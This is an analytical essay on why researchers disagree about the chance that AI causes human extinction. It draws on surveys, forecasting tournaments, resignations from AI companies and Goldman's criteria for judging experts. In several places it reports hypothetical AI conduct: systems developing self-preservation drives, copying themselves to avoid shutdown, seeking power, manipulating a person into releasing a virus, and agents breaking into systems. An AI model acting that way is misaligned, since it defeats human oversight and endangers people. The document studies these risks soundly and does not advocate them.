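David Robinson left OpenAI in early October, having helped to draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he warned as he left that the company works by trial and error, releasing systems and strengthening safeguards after something goes wrong. He thinks this guarantees occasional failures, which will become more serious as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

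Robinson's account is better evidence about OpenAI than about the probability of extinction, because he saw how the company prepared its launches but, like everyone else, has never observed a superintelligence. Outsiders could check parts of his account if OpenAI released its internal records.

### Researchers who reject the warnings

LeCun holds that today's AI systems pose no catastrophic risk, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*. On this point he is close to Hubinger and to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio, which concluded that deployed systems could not take control of humanity. They differ over what future systems will be able to do. LeCun also dismisses the percentages as gut feelings, and Hinton describes them in roughly the same way.

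Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, rejects the arguments that AI could end humanity. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, he calls them "sci-fi" that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking". He doesn't say in the quoted remarks which step of the argument he thinks is wrong.

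In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. He still considers one type of agent dangerous, the type that has hacking tools and few restrictions and runs for days without supervision. He wants companies to stop making these agents more powerful, and thinks they could do so with almost no loss of revenue. A researcher can therefore reject the extinction argument and still want a company to give up part of its capabilities work.

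Some security specialists are more cautious about taking sides. Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg sees the recent break-ins by AI agents mainly as security incidents, and thinks better security practice is a more achievable place to start than alignment. But he declines to predict the future and accepts that alignment looks harder than his own work.

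### Which warnings reach the public

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people had given the same warning before with much less effect. Newspapers have little to report about a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and stays in her job.

Headlines can also combine separate stories. Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, reported Robinson's departure under a headline that also quoted a "50% chance we all die". The estimate was Irving's, but a hurried reader could easily attribute it to Robinson. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which could lead to extinction but need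 not.

Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies to let researchers speak for themselves. It had published 12 of the interviews by the time SMARTmania described the project. Palisade acknowledges that the interviewees are not a representative sample. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety staff were over-represented.

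These examples show how selection happens, but not how far news coverage exaggerates concern. To measure that, someone would have to compare the estimates in coverage with those from a random sample of researchers.

### Are the warnings marketing?

David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fears about AI to get rules that would burden smaller competitors. Others suspect companies advertise the power of their products by calling them dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI say their calls for regulation are sincere, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. Guerrero-Saade thinks the doomsday arguments help the companies recruit.

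Coxon's case is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are only marketing. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, so he gains nothing if his warning raises the company's value. A commentator in Fortune (2026) thought this protected him from the charge of seeking profit.

The protection is incomplete, because Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him why, he replied, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Those shares might rise in value if he made AI look powerful, but they could fall if he persuaded governments to restrict OpenAI, and publicly accusing the company of irresponsibility would be unlikely to promote it.

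Giving up a job or shares is good evidence that researchers believe what they say about risk, but not that they are right. Some give up less than others by leaving. Axios points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably already received their shares. People who leave may also gain attention or a post at a safety organisation.

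It is harder to judge the sincerity of people who warn about AI while still drawing a salary from an AI company. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, writes that Hubinger, his former manager, means what he says. Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before anyone got rich from language models. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

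A company can also benefit from fears that its staff sincerely hold. If Anthropic describes AI as a possible threat to humanity, it will tend to attract people who agree and put off those who find the idea absurd. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more concerned because they have seen more, but many may have been worried before they arrived, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

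Employees also have reasons to hide their fears. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers use milder language in the press than in private. Employees told Palisade that their companies celebrated people who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Employees waiting for valuable shares have a further reason not to alarm investors or annoy their employer. But an Anthropic employee who thinks the warnings are exaggerated may also not want to contradict her managers in public.

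Because these pressures work in both directions, counting public warnings can't show whether private concern is higher or lower than public concern. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by an outside organisation, would remove some of the pressure and make it possible to calculate what share of staff are concerned.

### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to quit those companies. He argued that safety work there does too little to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he added that even the companies' safety staff contribute to the danger in some ways.

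Bengio accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer forms of AI, and his appeal also sought recruits for it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Benton reports that many safety researchers fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Benton chose to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, because he doubts that governments will restrain AI while the public can't see what happens inside the companies.

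Much of this dispute depends on what a company would do after a safety researcher resigns. Suppose she tests models for deception. If her employer hires someone equally good, the company's models are no less safe and she can do useful work elsewhere. If it leaves the post empty and releases the next model on the same date, that model gets less testing. If it can't release the model without her tests, her departure slows the company down, which is what Bengio wants. Outsiders rarely know which would happen, and the researcher may not either.

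Unlike her, Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and so helped to increase capabilities. Even so, he later said he was not sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more influence by staying and moving to safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

A resignation does not necessarily show fear of extinction either. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon. He puts the chance of doom at 25% but thinks alignment research is going better than expected, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports.

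Departures also affect the headcounts that outsiders use to judge a company. If every safety researcher followed Bengio's advice and left, the share of frontier company staff working on safety would fall to zero, because those researchers had put safety first.

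## Why researchers disagree

Even researchers with similar expertise, such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, disagree about how dangerous AI is. People have proposed several explanations for such disagreements. Sceptics may not know the arguments for concern, or those who study the risk may have chosen to do so because they were already worried. The two sides may expect different things from future AI, or want different kinds of evidence before they take a danger seriously. Employers and colleagues may also influence researchers' views.

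### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested the idea that sceptics don't know the safety literature. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 experts took part. They rated nine statements, based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

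| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
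| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

If the same people answered every question, at least 19% thought AGI was too far off to worry about but also thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 20% wanted researchers to be concerned about risks they considered overstated. These answers can be consistent, since a catastrophe does not have to involve AGI, and a researcher may think the public exaggerates a danger that specialists should still study.

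Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation tended to want researchers to be concerned. However, Field looked for answers that correlated and did not sort the respondents into groups. Opinions can correlate even if most people hold a mixture of the two views, so the survey is better evidence that certain beliefs go together than that experts divide into two camps.

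Respondents also rated their knowledge of several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. At least 37% had heard of this term, as 21% knew it fairly well or well and 16% knew a little. The other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field's abstract mistakenly reports that only 21% had heard of it.

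Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the link was weak (r = −.23). Differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Given the sampling error with 111 respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.05 to −.40.

Even that weak correlation may depend on a few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because each of their averages in the table is a whole number divided by seven. They were far less likely than the others to call the risks overstated. If all seven knew the term well, they could produce most of the correlation, even if knowing the term made no difference among everyone else.

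Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing the argument behind it. At least 14% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge but had never heard of instrumental convergence, the safety field's term for the reasoning behind that expectation, or had only heard of it. Safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar than their colleagues with advanced machine-learning concepts.

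Field also ran a small experiment to test whether learning about safety makes people more concerned, which a correlation can't show. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or other powerful technologies: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

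Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. Field takes this as support for the idea that experts hold settled worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show that. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past it, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. It therefore provides no evidence that ignorance makes researchers sceptical, and it doesn't rule the idea out.

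### Does studying the risk make people worry?

In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, modestly higher than the 5% from those who had thought little. The gap disappeared when Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with both groups giving an extremely bad outcome a median of 5%. Those who had thought more were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good outcome, giving it a median of 15% against 10%.

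It is safer to rely on the 9% and 5% than on a table in the same paper that suggests a much stronger link. In that table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. They imply that about 1,000 of the 1,734 people in the two groups gave more than 10%. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave 10% or more, so hardly any of the other 970 respondents could have done so. The 71% also contradicts the group's median, because if the median was 5%, at least half the group gave 5% or less.

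Grace and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret the link, since worry may come before study. Suppose two students read the same article about AI risk. One finds it alarming and reads about the subject for ten years, while the other finds it silly and never returns to it. If both become researchers, a survey would find the better-informed one more worried, even if nothing she read after that article changed her estimate of the risk.

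Safety specialists select themselves in the same way. Most of those in Field's sample had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the survey. People who think the danger is imaginary rarely apply for such fellowships.

It would be more informative to follow the same researchers for years, or to ask sceptics to study the arguments and see whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried the second approach twice.

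### Eighty hours with the other side

In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers behind the tournament, explains that people debating AI policy already assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely state what probability they start from. The tournament was meant to make those beliefs explicit.

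The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Grace and colleagues note that the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.49–10% for the AI experts and 0.10–0.75% for the superforecasters. Fifteen specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75%, and specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%.

The arguments changed neither side's views much. Some readers blamed the format because they suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, that too few of the experts knew much about machine learning, or that the discussion had petered out.

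*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that tried to answer these criticisms. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people whom the team expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

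Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on the importance of AI and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view and look for events that might change their minds.

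The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. Unlike the AI Impacts question, this definition leaves out a future in which billions of people survive under machine control.

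The two groups' estimates converged only slightly, and little of that was due to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and a fourth did so after moving some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

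Participants seem to have understood the views they rejected, since both groups listed much the same arguments for each side in a survey at the end. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that it is very hard to kill everyone, and that people would probably learn to control AI as it developed. The concerned group argued that nobody knows how to align very capable systems, that progress is fast, and that competition pushes companies to be careless. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them.

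Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for these sceptics' views, because they studied the case for concern for the equivalent of two working weeks and remained unconvinced. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who had kept their estimates below 1% after a tournament on the same subject, which would already have excluded anyone the arguments easily persuade. An AI researcher who has never considered the question might react differently.

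Opponents rarely convert each other in other fields either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked on joint projects with their intellectual opponents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could at least run a study together, whereas AI researchers can't run an experiment on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

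### Different expectations of the technology

Researchers who expect more from AI tend to worry about different things from those who expect less. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of the others. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 10% of the others.

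The difference is large in relative terms, but 95% of those who thought AGI was inevitable still worried most about something else. People who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing in AGI therefore seems to make people think more is at stake, without determining whether they are hopeful or afraid.

The wording also makes it unclear what the 5% covers. It probably refers to either existential risk or "alignment and control", or to each separately, because the two together made up about 7% of all answers, and their combined share would be higher among the people most likely to mention them.

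The sceptics and the concerned participants in the institute's project both expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed greatly about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Not all participants regarded this as a bad outcome, so these dates are forecasts of AI's power more than of harm.

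The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a thousand-year period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population through misaligned AI and a severe drop in human well-being. The median estimate was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group placed most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

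Some of the disagreement about P(doom) is about dates. Someone who expects disaster in 2300 will look like an optimist in a survey that asks about 2100. But different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain all of the disagreement. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but at the end of the 2023 project, the concerned group's median estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'.

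The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

Answers to the AI Impacts survey suggest that ordinary researchers are undecided about similar questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60%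 chance within thirty years. A researcher who expects AI to seek power and far surpass humans within months has good reason to be frightened, while one who expects neither can reasonably think there will be time to correct mistakes.

### What would change their minds

Participants in the project suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The most useful crux is one whose answer is uncertain and would make a large difference. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must then lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't happen, because her present estimate has to equal the average of the two:

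0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

The same arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they are more than 10% likely to ever raise that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, given a yes or no answer to each question. All the questions are about events by 2030.

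| Event | Concerned: yes / no | Sceptics: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The METR question was among the best for narrowing the disagreement between the groups. The sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance, but it would have raised their median estimate tenfold. If evaluators found nothing of the kind by 2030, the concerned group would worry somewhat less, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

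The answers to several popular questions would not have changed the median member's view of AI risk in either group: whether the American economy grew faster than 4% a year, whether AI could write academic articles and popular apps by itself, and whether governments required companies to test models before release. People who cite growth figures or new products in arguments about AI risk may therefore be using evidence that neither side thinks would settle the matter.

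The two groups were also uncertain about different things. Apart from the METR question, the concerned group mostly wanted to know whether alignment research was succeeding. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop weapons capable of causing extinction, or whether AI would show that it was dangerous by seeking power in the real world. Progress on one group's questions might therefore not change the other group's views.

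These estimates date from 2023, and participants considered each event separately. Several surprises in a row could change their minds much more than any single one. The team may also have missed better questions, and seven years may be too short to learn much about the rest of the century.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Because the world usually changes slowly, the sceptics thought human extinction within decades seemed very unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that drove large mammals extinct on most continents. Both starting points are reasonable, but they lead to very different initial estimates, and there are no observations of superintelligence to show which one fits.

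They also disagreed about how much to trust an argument with many steps. Sceptics pointed out that extinction would require a long series of failures. One concerned participant replied that survival would also require many things to go right. If extinction requires five things to happen, and each has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If survival instead requires five things, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is about 33% and the chance of extinction is about 67%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome a person treats as the default.

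Field relates the disagreement to a distinction drawn by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Engineers tend to begin with problems in present systems and ask which will get worse. People who take a more philosophical approach consider extremely advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current system could carry out. One of Field's respondents objected to a text that extrapolated from a graph, saying that trends can't be used to predict the future. Someone who holds this view will reject much of the case for concern before considering its conclusion, though a forecast that AI will remain harmless also extrapolates from the past.

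People can agree on all the evidence and still report different numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side has a star, and three others might have one. Someone asked how confident she is that a star will come up might answer 1/6, because she is sure of only one side. Someone else, asked whether a star could come up, might answer 4/6, because four sides could have one.

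Researchers who count only demonstrated dangers will give lower estimates of AI risk than those who count every danger that nobody has ruled out. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and recommends mathematical methods that report "belief" and "plausibility" separately. Surveys that ask for a single probability make respondents combine the two, and each respondent may do so differently.

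Researchers who disagree about the probability of a risk can still agree about what to do. Several of the sceptics objected to being seen as unconcerned. One considered a 1% risk high. Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high to accept.

### Interests, colleagues and the certainty trough

In the AI Impacts survey, people who work in industry and academics had the same median estimate of the risk, which suggests that employers' interests don't strongly influence these estimates. Employers may have more influence on other opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. They were also less likely than university researchers to name the environment as their main worry (0% against 2%), but more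 likely to name jobs (9% against 7%) or hype (7% against 4%), so loyalty to the industry alone doesn't seem to explain their answers.

Social position can affect which dangers people notice. Among the UCL respondents, 8% of women worried most about bias, compared with 4% of men. Women in the AI Impacts survey generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

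Colleagues may influence researchers' views more than employers do. For both sides in the institute's project, one of the most informative questions was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a careful colleague's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence. The other possibility is that participants simply defer to people they trust, and the project couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, researchers who hear mainly from one group will tend to change their views when that group does, so the number of people who share an opinion will overstate how many reached it independently.

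O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that distance from the technology matters too. They cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who used the term "certainty trough" to describe how the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step away. The people who build a system see its unexplained failures and know which results depended on luck. Managers, investors and users one step away mostly see the finished product, so they have fewer reasons to doubt it. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who distrust the technology or its makers, which is why a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

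O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports this idea and that researchers close to AI are more uncertain than the public debate suggests. But the published results compare researchers with the public and companies with universities, not people who build AI systems with those who only use or study them. The answers do show a wide range of opinion, but this doesn't mean that each researcher is uncertain, since a hundred researchers could hold a hundred different opinions and all be certain of them.

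The certainty trough also doesn't predict who should be more worried. An engineer who can't explain why a model behaves as it does might fear it more than an investor would, or might doubt that anyone could make it powerful enough to be dangerous. A survey could test the idea by asking researchers how directly they work on frontier models and what lowest and highest probabilities of catastrophe they consider reasonable. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the people who train the models should give the widest ranges.

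## What an outsider can conclude from divided experts

People who can't investigate a question themselves usually do well to believe the experts when the experts agree, but experts disagree about AI risk. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, points to the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers.

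### Experts on which question?

AI researchers know how to build and test AI systems, but whether those systems could cause human extinction also depends on biology, military security and politics, which few of them have studied. Grace and colleagues warn that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

Suppose a researcher arrives at 5% by multiplying three guesses: an 80% chance that AI will surpass people this century, a 25% chance that such systems would then pursue dangerous goals, and a 25% chance that people would fail to stop them. Her work helps her mostly with the first guess. On the last, she may know no more than any careful newspaper reader. If that figure could reasonably be anything from 5% to 100%, her total could be anything from 1% to 20%, which is nearly the whole range between Hanania's two quarters.

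No other profession covers the whole question either. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor quoted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science. These make him unusually well qualified to judge whether AI could create a deadly plague, but they are little evidence that he can predict how governments would react to one.

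### Goldman's tests

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who contradict each other. He suggested looking at five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each side gives, and how well it answers the other side;
- how many other experts agree;
- the experts' credentials, including what qualified people think of them;
- their interests and biases;
- their track record.

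Novices can rarely check an expert's premises, but Goldman thought they could sometimes notice that one side answers objections and the other avoids them. On AI risk, following the objections and replies often leads back to a premise that nobody can check. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, told Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Xing thinks such a project would probably fail because so many steps have to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. He compares it to building a Lego model without instructions. The obstacles Xing describes defeat today's scientists, but Larsen assumes an AI clever enough to overcome them. An outsider can learn from the exchange what they disagree about, but not who is right.

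Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The objection has some merit, because nobody can test a prediction of extinction in advance. But the claim that AI will never cause extinction is no easier to test. Both sides also make smaller claims that evaluators can check, for example about whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

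Credentials don't help an outsider much in deciding which experts to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same work, but Hinton and Bengio are very worried about AI risk and LeCun is not. The award is also evidence of skill with neural networks, which is only part of what judging AI risk requires.

Asking who stands to gain is most useful when one side has much more to gain than the other, as when tobacco companies paid scientists to study smoking. In the debate over AI risk, people on both sides have something to gain. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that some people suspect the warnings serve AI companies. Some critics of the warnings also have a stake in being right. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, are expanding their essay on AI as a "normal technology" into a book, as they mention in *At a glance*. An interest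 is a reason to check someone's claims more carefully, but when both sides have one, it is a poor way to choose between them.

### When agreement counts for less

Goldman argued that a large number of experts on one side is good evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. If a guru's followers accept whatever he says, a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

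If each expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, one expert's "yes" raises the odds of "yes" from even to 1.5 to 1 for an outsider with no opinion. If ten experts independently answer "yes", the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If nine of them are just repeating the tenth, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, then the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

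*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the general question on extinction in the AI Impacts survey. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, their combined answers would be about as informative as those of ten independent experts, and surveying another million researchers would add almost nothing.

Nobody has measured this correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero among people who trained in the same field and read the same papers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect that it is high. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then hear their colleagues repeat that belief. They also think that a high P(doom) has become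 a way for members of the AI safety community to show commitment. Sceptics who talk mainly to other sceptics would likewise reinforce each other's doubts.

### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. An outsider who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on the predicted day. No one has a track record of predicting human extinction, but many of the people who estimate that risk have also predicted the progress of AI.

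In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected most of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years, but they thought this one and five others would take longer. In the published ranking, the mathematics task comes after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), to which respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047.

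On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The company's model Claude had found it with his help, Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it in a remark quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because he helped, the proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's condition, and the last bit of human guidance might be the hardest to remove. Even so, a forecast that AI was more than twenty years from doing this alone now looks much too slow.

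A forecast of 50% by some date after 2047 allows for a much earlier success, so this one result can't show that the respondents' probabilities were wrong. But other forecasts have also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

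The institute's expert panel made a similar mistake with LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because that version of the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the best earlier models had solved one problem each but three between them.

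Some forecasters have done better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through a newsletter on AI or its posts on X. About three-quarters of them gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
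|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

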